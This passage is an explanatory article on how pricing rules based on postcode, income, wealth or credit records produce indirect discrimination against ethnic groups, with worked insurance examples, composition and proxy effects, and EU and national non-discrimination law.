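# How neutral pricing rules discriminate indirectly when income and ethnicity are correlated

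## How can a price rule that never mentions ethnicity fall harder on one ethnic group?

Indirect discrimination in pricing occurs when a seller sets prices by something other than ethnicity, such as a customer's postcode or income, and one ethnic group still pays more on average without sufficient justification. Insurers, lenders and online shops all vary their prices by such criteria. The seller may have no record of customers' ethnicity and no wish to treat any group worse. But in many countries income, wealth and address differ between ethnic groups, so a price that depends on any of them will usually differ between the groups too.

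An invented town has 10,000 households, 2,000 of which belong to an ethnic minority. Its two postcodes are North, which is poor and has 4,000 households, and South, which is better off and has 6,000. A car insurer charges €600 a year in North and €400 in South, and every household buys one policy. North is home to 1,200 (60%) of the minority households and 2,800 (35%) of the majority households. The average minority household therefore pays €520 and the average majority household €470.

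Next-door neighbours pay the same price whatever their ethnicity, and the €50 gap is between the two groups' averages. Most of the households that pay the higher price belong to the majority (2,800 of the 4,000 in North), while 800 minority households live in South and pay the lower price. The tariff therefore falls harder on the minority only on average, and many individual households are exceptions.

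### The basic terms

A protected characteristic is a trait, such as ethnic origin or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. *Non-discrimination law in Europe*, a primer for non-lawyers (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Baranowska and colleagues, 2024), lists six in the European Union's equality directives: age, disability, gender, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation. For the sale of goods and services, the directives cover only gender and racial or ethnic origin. Socioeconomic status, a person's position by income, wealth, education and occupation, is not one of the six.

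A neutral rule is a pricing rule that does not refer to a protected characteristic, such as the insurer's two-postcode tariff. A proxy is a permitted variable that carries information about a protected characteristic. The town's postcodes are weak proxies. A household picked at random has a 20% chance of belonging to the minority, compared with 30% for a household in North and about 13% for one in South. Guessing from the postcode that a North household belongs to the minority would still be wrong 70% of the time.

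Calling a variable a proxy therefore does not imply wrongdoing by the insurer. A postcode can help predict both ethnicity and car theft, and an insurer may care only about the theft. We cannot tell from the €50 gap alone whether it arises because minority households are more likely to live where premiums are high (a composition effect) or because the weight that the insurer's model gives to the postcode reflects the effect of ethnicity itself (a proxy effect).

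Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, as the insurer would if it added €50 to every minority household's bill. Indirect discrimination, in European and British law, means applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and that the seller cannot justify. The United States counterpart is disparate impact. The €50 gap is a disadvantage, but whether it is also discrimination depends on whether the insurer can justify the rule. An organisation can incur a fine even for accidental indirect discrimination.

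Customers can hardly discover such a gap on their own. The Oxford Law Blogs post *Price Discrimination, Algorithmic Decision-making, and European Non-discrimination Law* gives the example of an online bookshop that adapts its prices to the customer's location, and as a result people in mostly Roma streets pay 20% extra on average. A customer there may never learn that others pay less. Even a customer who did would not know that Roma customers in general pay more, because finding that out takes data on many customers and some way of telling who is Roma.

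### Charging for risk and charging what people will accept

Sellers who vary their prices do so for two quite different reasons, and the invented tariff fits either.

In risk-based pricing, a seller sets a price based on how much it expects the customer to cost. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law*, gives the example of an insurer that charges certain groups of drivers more because it expects them to have more accidents. A lender does the same when it charges higher interest to borrowers it thinks are more likely to default. In willingness-to-pay pricing, the seller sets a price based on what it expects the customer to accept, regardless of the cost of serving them.

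Economists use "price discrimination" only for pricing based on willingness to pay. *Discrimination grounds and personalised pricing* (Heidary, van der Rest and Custers, 2024) explains that the term does not cover a higher premium for a riskier driver or a higher charge for a longer delivery. The term also implies no blame. Economists call a student discount price discrimination, for example, and few people object to such discounts. This usage often causes confusion because lawyers take "discrimination" to mean something unlawful, and unlawful discrimination can also occur in risk-based pricing.

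In the town example, if cars in North cost the insurer €200 a year more in claims, the surcharge is risk-based. If claims are the same in both postcodes but the insurer charges more in North because people there seldom compare offers, the surcharge is willingness-to-pay pricing. The minority pays €50 more on average in both cases, so one needs the insurer's claims data to tell them apart. A single quote can also combine the two. The insurer can start from its expected claims cost, which is its modelled estimate of what a policy will cost in claims, and add a margin that depends on how likely the customer is to go elsewhere. The difference matters legally because a seller who can show that a surcharge reflects higher costs has a different defence from one who can show only that it raises profit.

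Willingness-to-pay pricing can charge poorer people more, because people with few alternatives may end up paying a high price even if having little money makes them reluctant to. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes an American online shop that, journalists found in 2012, charged customers in the countryside more than customers in large cities. A city customer who disliked the online price could walk to a competitor, while a rural customer might have had to travel for hours. Rural Americans are on average poorer than people in large cities, so poorer customers tended to pay more, probably without anyone at the shop intending it.

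### Income and wealth by ethnic group

How much this matters depends on how strongly socioeconomic status and ethnicity are correlated. In the United States, official surveys record people's race, and the socioeconomic differences between racial groups are large.

| Group | Median household income, 2025 | Median household wealth, 2025 (provisional) |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | $126,300 | $677,600 |
| White | $91,930 | $332,100 |
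| Hispanic | $73,260 | $79,600 |
| Black | $59,980 | $36,800 |

The income figures are Census Bureau data reported in *Household income hits record, but lower earners lose ground* (Contreras, 2026). The wealth figures are based on the Survey of Consumer Finances, which the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, runs every three years. Wealth means assets minus debts, and the white, Black and Asian groups in the wealth column exclude Hispanic households.

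The exact levels for white, Hispanic and Asian households in the wealth column are best treated as provisional. The column comes from a Pew Research Center analysis, DeSilver (2026), *The Median Wealth of Black U.S. Households Has Fallen by a Quarter*, which Pew took down on the day it appeared. Pew gave no reason and left only a notice, under the new title *How Household Wealth Varies by Race and Ethnicity in the U.S*, that the analysis was under further review. The Black median of $36,800 does not depend on Pew alone. The radio station Columbus' BIN 1230 had reported the same figure in October, in *Black Household Wealth Plummeted 25% In Three Years, New Data Shows* (2026), along with rising medians for the other three groups. An opinion article by Parker and Williams (2026), *Black Wealth Fell by a Quarter. The Next Congress Must Respond*, repeated the figure in November.

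Even with a generous allowance for error, the gap between the two groups is much larger in the wealth column than in the income column. The white median is about one and a half times the Black median for income and about nine times for wealth. A seller who prices by something close to wealth, such as home ownership or the ability to pay a year's premium at once, will probably separate the two groups more sharply than one who prices by salary. The ratio of nine exaggerates the gap a little, because any ratio grows as its smaller number approaches zero.

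Recent changes in income are harder to interpret than income levels. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) reports that median family income rose 7% after inflation between its last two surveys but fell for Black and Asian families. Contreras reports a 4.8% rise for Black households. These findings are broadly consistent because they cover different periods. The Federal Reserve asks about income in the year before each survey, so it compares 2021 with 2024, whereas Contreras's Census figure covers only the change from 2024 to 2025.

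Despite the differences between these medians, income is not a good guide to any one person's ethnicity. An American household at the 90th percentile earned about $261,300 in 2025, more than 13 times as much as a household at the 10th. A ratio of one and a half between two groups is modest compared with that spread. There are very many poor white households and a good number of rich Black ones. A price based on income will still shift the group averages, much as the postcode does in the invented town.

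Britain's official breakdown of wealth by ethnic group is older, covering April 2016 to March 2018. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) put median household wealth in that period at £286,600, LBC reported. The median was £34,000 for households with a Black African head and £314,000 for those with a white British head, again about nine times as much. White British households were 18 times as likely as Bangladeshi ones to be in the wealthiest fifth, which began at £865,400.

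Newer British figures may not be better. ONS's *Household total wealth in Great Britain* (2025) gives an overall median of £293,700 for April 2020 to March 2022. But the office has suspended the survey's accreditation because of concerns about estimates "at a granular level", and medians for small ethnic groups are among the most granular. It also expected response rates to fall further.

Age, housing and occupation explain part of the British gap. City AM's *UK has ‘significant’ ethnic wealth gaps, latest data suggest* reports that households from ethnic minorities are more often young, renting and in lower-paid work, all of which are associated with lower wealth. Yet many of the gaps remained after statisticians took such characteristics into account. A seller who already uses these variables can therefore still learn something about a customer's ethnicity from the customer's wealth.

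Broad ethnic categories also hide large differences in wealth. The LSE's *Large ethnic differences in wealth at all levels of net worth* (2023) describes research in which the typical white Briton had a household net worth of £140,000 and the typical British Indian £160,000, while the typical person of Bangladeshi, Black Caribbean or Black African background had no significant net worth. The study evidently measures wealth differently from the ONS, so the pound amounts are not comparable. After allowing for age, housing tenure and similar factors, however, the ONS found no statistically significant difference between Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and Black African households. The unadjusted figures are the relevant ones for the average price under a wealth-based rule, because the seller charges people according to the wealth they have, regardless of how they came by it.

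### Migration background is not the same as ethnicity

Some countries classify people by migration background instead of ethnic group, using the country of birth or nationality of a person or their parents. Statistics Netherlands, for example, classifies residents by where they and their parents were born. Researchers often have to use migration background as a substitute for ethnicity. The two overlap, but a person can belong to an ethnic minority without having a migration background, or the reverse.

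A child born in Amsterdam to two German parents has a migration background, though few people would consider that child part of a disadvantaged ethnic minority. A Roma family that has lived in the same country for centuries has no migration background. The grandchildren of immigrants from Turkey or Suriname are the case that will matter more with time. They drop out of the category if their parents were born in the Netherlands, but their surname, appearance and quite possibly their neighbourhood still mark them as members of a minority. A comparison by migration background then counts them as part of the majority, so the measured gap can shrink or grow for reasons unrelated to how sellers treat anyone.

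Migration also has an effect separate from ethnicity, because someone who arrived last year has had no time to build up savings or a record with local lenders. A rule that charges more for a short record therefore tends to burden recent arrivals, and with them the ethnic groups that include many recent arrivals. Legally, ethnic origin is a protected characteristic, but the EU's Racial Equality Directive does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality.

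### Why postcodes and credit records are informative

Shops and insurers rarely know a customer's wealth, but they know the address and can sometimes buy a credit record. Both reflect wealth and, through it, ethnicity, but each is also linked to ethnicity more directly.

For addresses the connection is residential segregation, the tendency of groups to live in different places. A common measure of it is the index of dissimilarity. For each neighbourhood *i*, let *aᵢ* be the share of all minority households that live there and *bᵢ* the share of all majority households. The index is then

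D = ½ × Σ |*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*|

and it runs from 0, when both groups spread over the neighbourhoods in the same proportions, to 1, when they share no neighbourhood at all. In the invented town the shares are 60% and 35% in North and 40% and 65% in South, so D is 0.25. Put differently, a quarter of the minority households would have to move from North to South before the two groups were equally spread.

If a price depends only on the neighbourhood, the difference between the two groups' average prices is at most the index D times the price difference between the most expensive and the cheapest neighbourhood. With only two neighbourhoods, the difference equals this maximum: 0.25 × €200 = €50. Dividing a town into smaller areas can raise D but never lower it. An insurer that moves from whole postcodes to single streets can therefore price risk more accurately, but this also leaves room for a larger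 gap between ethnic groups. Whether the gap grows depends on which streets get higher prices.

Ethnic segregation matters more for prices because neighbourhoods also differ in how well off their residents are. In the Federal Reserve's *Overall Financial Well-Being*, 59% of American adults in low- or moderate-income neighbourhoods were at least doing okay financially in 2025, against 79% in middle- or upper-income ones. The range by family income was wider, from 45% of those below $25,000 to 91% of those at $100,000 or more. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because it sets the extremes of four income brackets against a two-way split of neighbourhoods, but it fits the common-sense view that an address is a rougher guide to someone's finances than their income is. A seller who uses postcodes because incomes are unavailable will misjudge many people.

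The link between wealth and ethnicity persists partly because wealth changes slowly. People build it up over a working life and pass it to their children, so a household's savings today depend partly on which jobs and homes were open to the previous generation. Two families with the same salary can therefore own very different amounts. LBC's account of the ONS findings mentions differences between ethnic groups in employment, home ownership and pension saving, which are the usual ways people build wealth.

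A credit record indirectly measures who had savings to fall back on. It lists past loans and whether the borrower paid on time. A household with savings can absorb a broken boiler or a month without work, but one with the same income and no savings may miss a payment, which remains on file after the trouble has passed. A lender has some reason to expect a late payer to pay late again, so the record may also be a sound predictor of cost.

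Since these variables overlap, removing one from a tariff may achieve little. An insurer that stops using postcodes but keeps home ownership and a credit score still has two variables tied to wealth, and its model can give them some of the weight the postcode had. Heidary and colleagues note more generally that data sellers may legally use can be strongly associated with data the law protects.

### When the minority is the richer group

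In the invented town, the minority is poor and the insurer charges more in poor areas. If either of these were reversed, the majority would pay more on average. For example, if the insurer charged €600 in South and €400 in North, the average minority household would pay €480 and the average majority household €530.

A minority also pays more when it is richer than the majority and the rule charges richer customers more. This case is realistic. In the United States, the median Asian household's income is more than a third higher than the median white household's, and British Indians are somewhat wealthier than white Britons, according to the LSE's figures. If such groups are concentrated in affluent districts, a shop that raises its prices there because it expects residents to pay them is likely to make these groups bear more than their share of the increase. The same shop would, on average,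 charge Bangladeshi households in Britain less, which is one reason to be careful with a category as broad as "Asian".

The best-known example of a neutral pricing rule that burdened an ethnic group comes from the Princeton Review, a tutoring company that set its prices by location. Heidary and colleagues recount that its Asian customers were almost twice as likely as others to face a higher price. Zuiderveen Borgesius presumes that the company did not intend to charge Asian customers more. It may have tested different prices in different areas and kept the higher ones where people continued to buy, which would be willingness-to-pay pricing whether or not those areas were rich.

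Prices set by area also affect people who are unlike their neighbours. The Oxford Law Blogs post describes a hypothetical shop that raises its prices in a postcode where 90% of residents ignore prices, mostly because they are wealthy. A poor student who rents a room there also pays the higher price. A low-income family from an otherwise prosperous minority does too, if it has settled near relatives in an expensive district.

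## How does a correlation between income and ethnicity become a price gap?

An insurer that wants to price by income usually estimates how much income matters by fitting a model to its past claims. The model is a formula that calculates a customer's expected claims cost from what the insurer knows about them, giving each variable the weight that best predicts the claims. If the insurer leaves out ethnicity, and ethnicity is related to both income and claims, the weight on income reflects part of the difference in claims between ethnic groups.

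### A worked example

Suppose a car insurer has 1,000 customers and knows only whether each has a high or a low income. Low-income customers make up 30% of the 800 majority customers and 60% of the 200 minority customers. Customers with a low income cost €100 a year more in claims. Minority customers cost another €60 a year at each income level because of something the insurer does not record, such as parking on the street instead of in a garage.

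| | High income | Low income |
|---|---|---|
| Majority customers | 560 | 240 |
| Minority customers | 80 | 120 |
| Average cost, majority | €400 | €500 |
| Average cost, minority | €460 | €560 |
| Unaware price | €407.50 | €520 |

The insurer cannot tell customers within an income group apart, so its best estimate of each customer's cost is the group average. One in eight high-income customers belongs to the minority, so the group's average cost is 400 + 60/8 = €407.50. Among low-income customers, the share is one in three and the average is 500 + 60/3 = €520. These are the unaware prices, the best estimates from the permitted variables alone, with ethnicity left out. The average majority customer pays €441.25 and the average minority customer €475, a gap of €33.75.

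The same calculation works for any number of variables. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *Insurance Pricing*, write the unaware price for a customer with permitted characteristics *x* as

μ(*x*) = μ(*x*, 0) × P(D = 0 | *x*) + μ(*x*, 1) × P(D = 1 | *x*)

Here μ(*x*, *d*) is the expected cost of a customer with characteristics *x* in group *d*, and P(D = *d* | *x*) is the probability that a customer with those characteristics belongs to that group. In their example D is sex, but it can equally be ethnicity. The insurer never has to calculate these probabilities. They enter the price because the two groups make up different shares of the customers with each set of characteristics.

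### The composition effect and the proxy effect

Let X be 1 for a low income and 0 for a high one, and let D be 1 for a minority customer and 0 for anyone else. The costs in the table then follow the formula

cost = *a* + *b*X + *c*D

with *a* = 400, *b* = 100 and *c* = 60. A model fitted to income alone gives X the weight *b* + *c*δ, where

δ = Cov(X, D) / Var(X)

The covariance, Cov(X, D), measures how strongly low income and minority membership go together, and the variance, Var(X), measures how much income varies. Because X has only two values, δ is the minority's share of low-income customers minus its share of high-income customers, which is 1/3 − 1/8, or about 0.21. The weight on low income is therefore 100 + 60 × (1/3 − 1/8) = €112.50, which is the difference between the two unaware prices.

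Low-income customers cost €112.50 more than high-income customers on average, but only €100 of this difference is linked to income itself. The other €12.50 arises because the low-income group contains more minority customers. Statisticians call this €12.50 omitted-variable bias.

To get the price gap between the ethnic groups, multiply the weight by the difference in their shares of low-income customers, which is 60% − 30% = 0.30:

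0.30 × (100 + 12.50) = 30 + 3.75 = €33.75

The €30 is the composition effect, and it would remain even if minority and majority customers with the same income cost the same. The €3.75 is the proxy effect. It arises only if the groups differ in cost at the same income and income is correlated with ethnicity, because the product *c*δ is zero if either is zero.

Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, derives the same formula for an imaginary society where monthly salaries rise by 100 for each year of education and are 500 lower for immigrants. A model fitted to ten people's education and salaries, without their ethnicity, estimates that each year of education adds 128 instead of 100. This kind of bias stays the same however many people the sample contains.

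Žliobaitė concludes that leaving ethnicity out is likely to amplify discrimination, but that depends on what the result is compared with. Immigrants in the example earn 760 less on average, and education accounts for 260 of that. The model without ethnicity gives a difference of about 333, which is more than the 260 that education justifies but less than half of the gap in the data.

A variable can predict ethnicity well without producing any proxy effect. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two permitted variables. The first has a correlation of 0.1 with the protected characteristic and determines the expected claim. The second has a correlation of 0.9 but does not affect the expected claim, so it gets no weight in the price. The proxy effect is zero, but prices still differ between the groups because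 of the first variable's weak correlation. *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2026) states more generally that if the protected characteristic adds nothing to the prediction of claims once the permitted variables are known, the unaware price equals the discrimination-free price, which uses the same group weights for every customer.

The effects also depend on who an insurer's customers are. A competitor with the same costs per customer would have neither effect if the same share of its customers in each ethnic group had low incomes. Two insurers can therefore use the same variables and fitting method and end up with different price gaps.

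### Why deleting ethnicity does not close the gap

The insurer in the example never used ethnicity, so it cannot close the price gap by removing ethnicity. If it had used ethnicity, it would have charged each of the four groups its own average cost, and minority customers would have paid €520 on average, compared with €430 for the majority. Leaving ethnicity out narrows the gap from €90 to €33.75, but it cannot remove the composition effect, and it creates the proxy effect.

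Leaving ethnicity out of a pricing model changes little when ethnicity makes no difference to cost at a given income. Gillis and Spiess (2019) showed this in *Big Data and Discrimination*, using simulated loans based on real mortgage applications from Boston. They fitted a model to 2,000 borrowers, with about 50 variables each, and used it to predict defaults among 2,000 others. The predictions differed between white, Black and Hispanic borrowers, and most of the difference remained when they removed race from the model. Some remained even when they also removed the ten variables most closely correlated with race. Race had no direct effect on default in the simulation, so the remaining difference came from other characteristics that did affect default and that differed between the groups.

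Even with the proxy effect, the minority can pay less than it costs to insure. In the worked example, the average minority customer pays €45 less than the insurer spends on their claims, while the average majority customer pays €11.25 more. Low-income majority customers do worst, paying €20 above their average cost. An insurer could reasonably point this out if accused of overcharging the minority. But the €60 cost difference is itself an average. A low-income minority customer with a garage pays the same €520 as one who parks on the street, even though parking accounts for the whole €60.

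If the insurer asks where customers park, it can charge for street parking directly. The weight on low income then falls back to €100, and the proxy effect disappears. The gap between the ethnic groups grows to €90, all of it due to differences in composition, because minority customers now pay their full average cost. Better data can therefore eliminate a proxy effect while widening the price gap.

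Whether a difference counts as composition or proxy thus depends partly on which variables the insurer has. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) discusses this problem for postcodes. Someone testing a decision for racial bias might leave out postcodes because they are a proxy for race. But if postcodes also contain information relevant to the decision, leaving them out distorts the measured effect of race.

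For the same reason, the term *c* does not show that ethnicity causes claims, only that a difference remains between the groups after accounting for the recorded variables. Barry and Charpentier (2022), in *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance*, describe an 1896 book by Frederick Hoffman, whom the insurer Prudential supported. Hoffman took the higher mortality of Black Americans as evidence of an innate racial difference, where others would have looked for environmental and social causes. They also describe 1980s American lawsuits over the use of gender in car insurance. The plaintiffs argued that women had lower claims because they drove fewer miles, so insurers should price by mileage.

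### Two meanings of "indirect discrimination"

Lawyers and statisticians can disagree about how much indirect discrimination a tariff contains because they are measuring different things. Lindholm and colleagues find two ideas in the EU's rules on sex discrimination in insurance: permitted variables should not stand in for the protected characteristic, and the pricing practice should not put either sex at a disadvantage. They use the first because it has a precise statistical definition, while disadvantage has several competing mathematical definitions.

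In the worked example, a statistician who uses the narrower meaning would object to the €3.75 proxy effect, while a lawyer who starts from the disadvantage would look at the full €33.75 gap. Even if the insurer removed the entire proxy effect, minority customers would still pay €30 more on average. Whether the insurer may charge that €30 depends on whether it can justify the difference.

In US legal scholarship, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) make a similar distinction in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*. They treat proxy discrimination as a special case of disparate impact. A practice with a disparate impact is proxy discrimination only if it is useful to the firm at least partly because of its link with the protected group.

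They illustrate this with an imaginary life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to genetic tests for BRCA variants, which are strongly associated with certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to have a family history of these cancers, so it is a proxy for genetic risk. The surcharge also falls mainly on Black customers. But membership would presumably predict claims just as well in a model that included race, so by this definition the insurer is not using it as a proxy for race.

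The same test shows that income in the worked example is mostly useful in its own right and slightly useful as a proxy for ethnicity. If the insurer added ethnicity to its model, the weight on low income would fall from €112.50 to €100.

In insurance, the idea of proxies as omitted-variable bias goes back at least to a report by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, according to *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022). The Commission wrote that a variable might act "in whole or in part" as a proxy for race, ethnicity or income when the model excluded them. Economists have since tested for this by adding the protected characteristic to the model and checking how much the variable's weight changes.

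### How many variables can rebuild ethnicity

Income predicts ethnicity poorly in the worked example, as postcodes did in the invented town. Even among low-income customers, two thirds belong to the majority. The price gap is still clear because most of it comes from the two groups having different shares of low-income customers, and does not depend on identifying anyone's ethnicity.

The proxy effect is much more sensitive to how well the permitted variables predict ethnicity. With income alone, it equals *c* times the square of the correlation between income and ethnicity. Here the correlation is 0.25, so the proxy effect is €60 × 0.25² = €3.75. With several variables, R², the share of the variation in ethnicity that they jointly explain, replaces the squared correlation. If the variables predicted every customer's ethnicity perfectly, R² would be 1 and the proxy effect would be the full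 €60.

Suppose the insurer also knows which customers use a certain messaging app. At both income levels, 80% of minority customers and 10% of majority customers use it. Within each ethnic group, users and non-users have the same claims. A model that estimates a separate price for each combination of income and app use would still charge low-income customers €548 if they use the app and €506 if they do not. High-income customers would pay €432 if they use it and about €402 if they do not. R² rises from about 0.06 to 0.46, the proxy effect from €3.75 to about €27.70, and the whole price gap to about €57.70.

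An automatic fitting procedure will give the app weight because it improves the prediction of claims, even if nobody at the insurer notices that the app is more popular with the minority. In real data the same thing can happen through dozens of harmless-looking variables. A shopping habit, a type of phone and a neighbourhood may each be a weak proxy for ethnicity but form a good one together. Flexible models can also pick up combinations, such as a postcode that indicates ethnicity only for customers below a certain age. Gillis and Spiess argue that in very large datasets the remaining variables can routinely reconstruct the one the firm removed.

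Prince and Schwarcz expect bans on obvious proxies to achieve little. They argue that a model without genetic test results or family history could still predict genetic risk from television viewing, spending and location. They call unintentional proxy discrimination "virtually inevitable" when a forbidden trait is directly predictive. A trait is directly predictive, in their sense, if no permitted data captures its predictive power more directly. Genetic risk is an example because genes themselves affect health.

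The argument is weaker for ethnicity. If minority drivers have higher claims because of parking, an insurer with good parking data gains nothing by predicting their ethnicity. Prince and Schwarcz themselves consider proxy discrimination least likely when a trait predicts the outcome only through something else that a firm could measure, and they note that cheaper data can reduce the problem in such cases. So more data can strengthen the proxy effect by helping a model reconstruct ethnicity, but it may also weaken the effect by including the factor that made ethnicity useful. Which effect is larger will depend on the market and on what insurers are able and allowed to measure.

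A firm that wants to drop variables correlated with ethnicity has no obvious rule for deciding which ones to drop. Barocas and Selbst (2015) gave an example from hiring in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, their joint testimony to the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Evolv, a company that predicted how long employees would stay, found that the distance between home and work was one of its best predictors. Because of residential segregation, distance could be highly correlated with race, and Evolv left it out, though other companies used it. Barocas and Selbst saw no clear way to decide how strong such a correlation must be to be worrying, or how relevant a variable must be to justify keeping it.

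It can also be hard to say which variable is the proxy. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* considers a model with two nearly identical variables. Ridge regression, a common fitting method that keeps weights small, may give each variable half of the total weight, and if the insurer removes one, the other gets all of it. An auditor who tests whether either variable stands in for the other will find that both do. When many variables overlap, it makes more sense to ask how much of the whole price is due to proxying than to look for a single proxy.

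### Gaps that come from willingness to pay

The price gaps described so far began with differences in expected cost. A seller that sets prices by willingness to pay can produce a similar gap even if all its customers cost the same to serve, by charging more to those who have few alternatives or little time to compare offers.

A standard result in economics shows how much more. Let *k* be the cost of serving a customer, and let ε be the price elasticity, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. If ε is constant and greater than 1, the most profitable price is

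*p* = *k* × ε / (ε − 1)

Suppose every customer costs €400 to serve, high-income customers have an elasticity of 9, and low-income customers have an elasticity of 5 because they have less time to shop around. The seller then charges high-income customers €450 and low-income customers €500. With the same shares of low-income customers as before, minority customers pay 0.30 × 50 = €15 more on average. This gap is a composition effect, although none of it reflects a difference in cost.

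A proxy effect can also contribute. If fewer competitors advertise in the minority's language, minority customers see fewer offers than majority customers with the same income. A seller who tests prices by postcode will then find that people in some areas accept higher prices, partly because more minority customers live there. The earlier formula still applies, but *c* now stands for a difference in the prices the groups will accept.

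The gap can also favour the minority. People with little money often have good reason to look for a bargain, and if low-income customers had the elasticity of 9, they would pay €450 and the minority would pay €15 less on average. Willingness-to-pay pricing can charge poor people more or less, depending on whether a lack of money or a lack of alternatives matters more in the market.

An insurer that adds a margin to its expected claims cost might remove every proxy effect from the cost model and then bring one back through the margin. Huang and Hooker (2026) warn in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* that customers' responses to prices and the insurer's price optimisation can undo the fairness of an underlying cost model, citing two 2025 studies that Huang co-wrote. They therefore recommend testing the premiums that customers face.

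People can add such margins too. Gillis and Spiess describe a series of American mortgage lawsuits from around 2008. Lenders set a base rate, called the par rate, then allowed their employees and brokers to charge more and gave them a financial incentive to do so. The plaintiffs argued that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid higher interest and fees even after allowing for the par rate. If the par rate already covers default risk, a difference above it is hard to attribute to that risk. But brokers may have responded to how much a borrower seemed willing to pay, to the borrower's neighbourhood, or directly to race. They left no record of their reasoning, so nobody could tell which of these influenced the price.

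### When the cost data are biased

A cost model can also be wrong because its input figures are wrong. Suppose minority and majority customers with the same income cost the same, but the insurer's staff overestimate the eventual cost of minority customers' open claims by €60. The insurer then has the same figures as in the table at the start, fits the same model and charges the same €407.50 and €520. The proxy effect is again €3.75, but this time it comes from the staff's error rather than a real difference in cost.

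The insurer can correct this mistake after settling the claims by comparing its estimates with what it paid. Other mistakes may last longer. In their testimony, Barocas and Selbst point out that a model treats its training examples as the truth, so prejudice in past assessments carries over into new ones. They also warn that some groups appear too rarely in the records for a model to predict well. Their examples concern hiring, but a lender that used to turn down most minority applicants has a similar problem, because it never found out whether those applicants would have repaid. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) add that a pattern that looks useful may simply be an existing pattern of exclusion.

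Sometimes the permitted variable is biased instead of the cost. Gillis and Spiess discuss credit scores that treat loans from finance companies less favorably than loans from banks. If minority borrowers use finance companies more often, their scores will understate how reliably they repay. In the notation above, *c* is then negative, because minority borrowers cost the lender less than other borrowers with the same score.

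If X in the worked example instead stands for a low credit score and *c* is −60, with everything else unchanged, minority customers cost €400 on average and majority customers still cost €430. The unaware prices are €392.50 for a high score and €480 for a low one, so minority customers pay €445 on average and majority customers €418.75. The proxy effect is −€3.75, which slightly narrows the gap, but minority customers still pay €26.25 more despite costing less. Leaving ethnicity out of the model prevents it from being used to correct for the biased score. A test for only a positive proxy effect would miss this problem.

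People can also disagree about what the cost data should measure. Barry and Charpentier describe hearings in the United States on why credit scores predict insurance claims. Insurers said that people with better scores were more careful. Public representatives said that the scores predicted who would file a claim after an accident, not who would have an accident. If the representatives were right, a driver who can afford to pay for a dent gets a better price than an equally careful driver who cannot. The data would then measure the insurer's costs accurately but give a biased measure of how carefully people drive.

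Even an accurately measured cost may result from earlier discrimination. From the 1960s, civil rights campaigners in the United States criticised redlining, the practice of refusing to insure or lend in certain areas, many of them predominantly Black. According to Barry and Charpentier, redlining led to worse services and infrastructure in some cities. If those conditions still cause more damage to homes and cars, an insurer that prices by postcode today will correctly measure a higher cost in these areas and charge their residents for it.

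## Which pricing criteria does European law treat as neutral?

A car insurer in the EU that charges members of an ethnic minority €50 extra breaks the law even if they cost it €50 more in claims. If it instead charges €50 extra in a postcode where many of them live, it may be able to defend the price with the same claims data. The Racial Equality Directive, the EU law of 2000 against ethnic discrimination, has few exceptions to its ban on direct discrimination. They cover jobs that genuinely require a certain ethnic origin and measures that compensate a group for disadvantage, and neither lets a seller charge a minority more. A seller accused of indirect discrimination can plead objective justification, the defence that a rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

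The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has been just as strict about sex. In *Test-Achats* (2011), it ruled against using gender to set insurance premiums, even though gender helps to predict claims, as Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues point out in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024).

Income, wealth and address count as neutral criteria, and under EU law so does country of birth on its own. It is less clear whether a category such as "non-Western", which combines several facts about a person's origin, is neutral. A seller who chooses a neutral criterion for ethnic reasons can still be discriminating directly.

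### Income, wealth and social position

A price based on income or wealth is neutral. The EU equality directives do not protect socioeconomic status, so customers who pay more because they are poor can invoke the directives only by claiming discrimination based on ethnic origin or gender. In the worked example, the low-income majority customers got the worst deal of the four groups, but their poverty alone would give them no claim.

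The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights both list "social origin" and "property" among the forbidden grounds for discrimination. But the Charter mainly binds the EU's institutions and member states when they apply EU law, and the Convention binds states, so a customer cannot normally use either against a shop.

Credit is a partial exception. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, forbids discrimination on any of the Charter's grounds in the conditions for granting credit. It still allows conditions to differ when objective criteria justify the difference, and a borrower's ability to repay would very likely be one such criterion. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the ban covers the interest rate as well as the decision to lend.

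Several countries go further in their own laws. Belgium's general anti-discrimination law lists wealth and social origin or condition as protected grounds. Bulgarian law lists property status, and Hungarian law lists social origin and financial status. France added place of residence in 2014 and vulnerability resulting from a person's economic situation in 2016, so a French customer could in principle challenge a postcode surcharge without mentioning ethnicity.

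Laws against wealth discrimination can be more lenient than the EU ban on direct ethnic discrimination. In Belgium, a seller may justify even a direct distinction by wealth if it serves a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. Without this defence, banks could hardly ask applicants about their income.

Socioeconomic status is not one of the nine protected characteristics in Britain's Equality Act 2010. The Act also contains a duty to consider socioeconomic disadvantage, but that duty applies to public bodies, not sellers.

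### District

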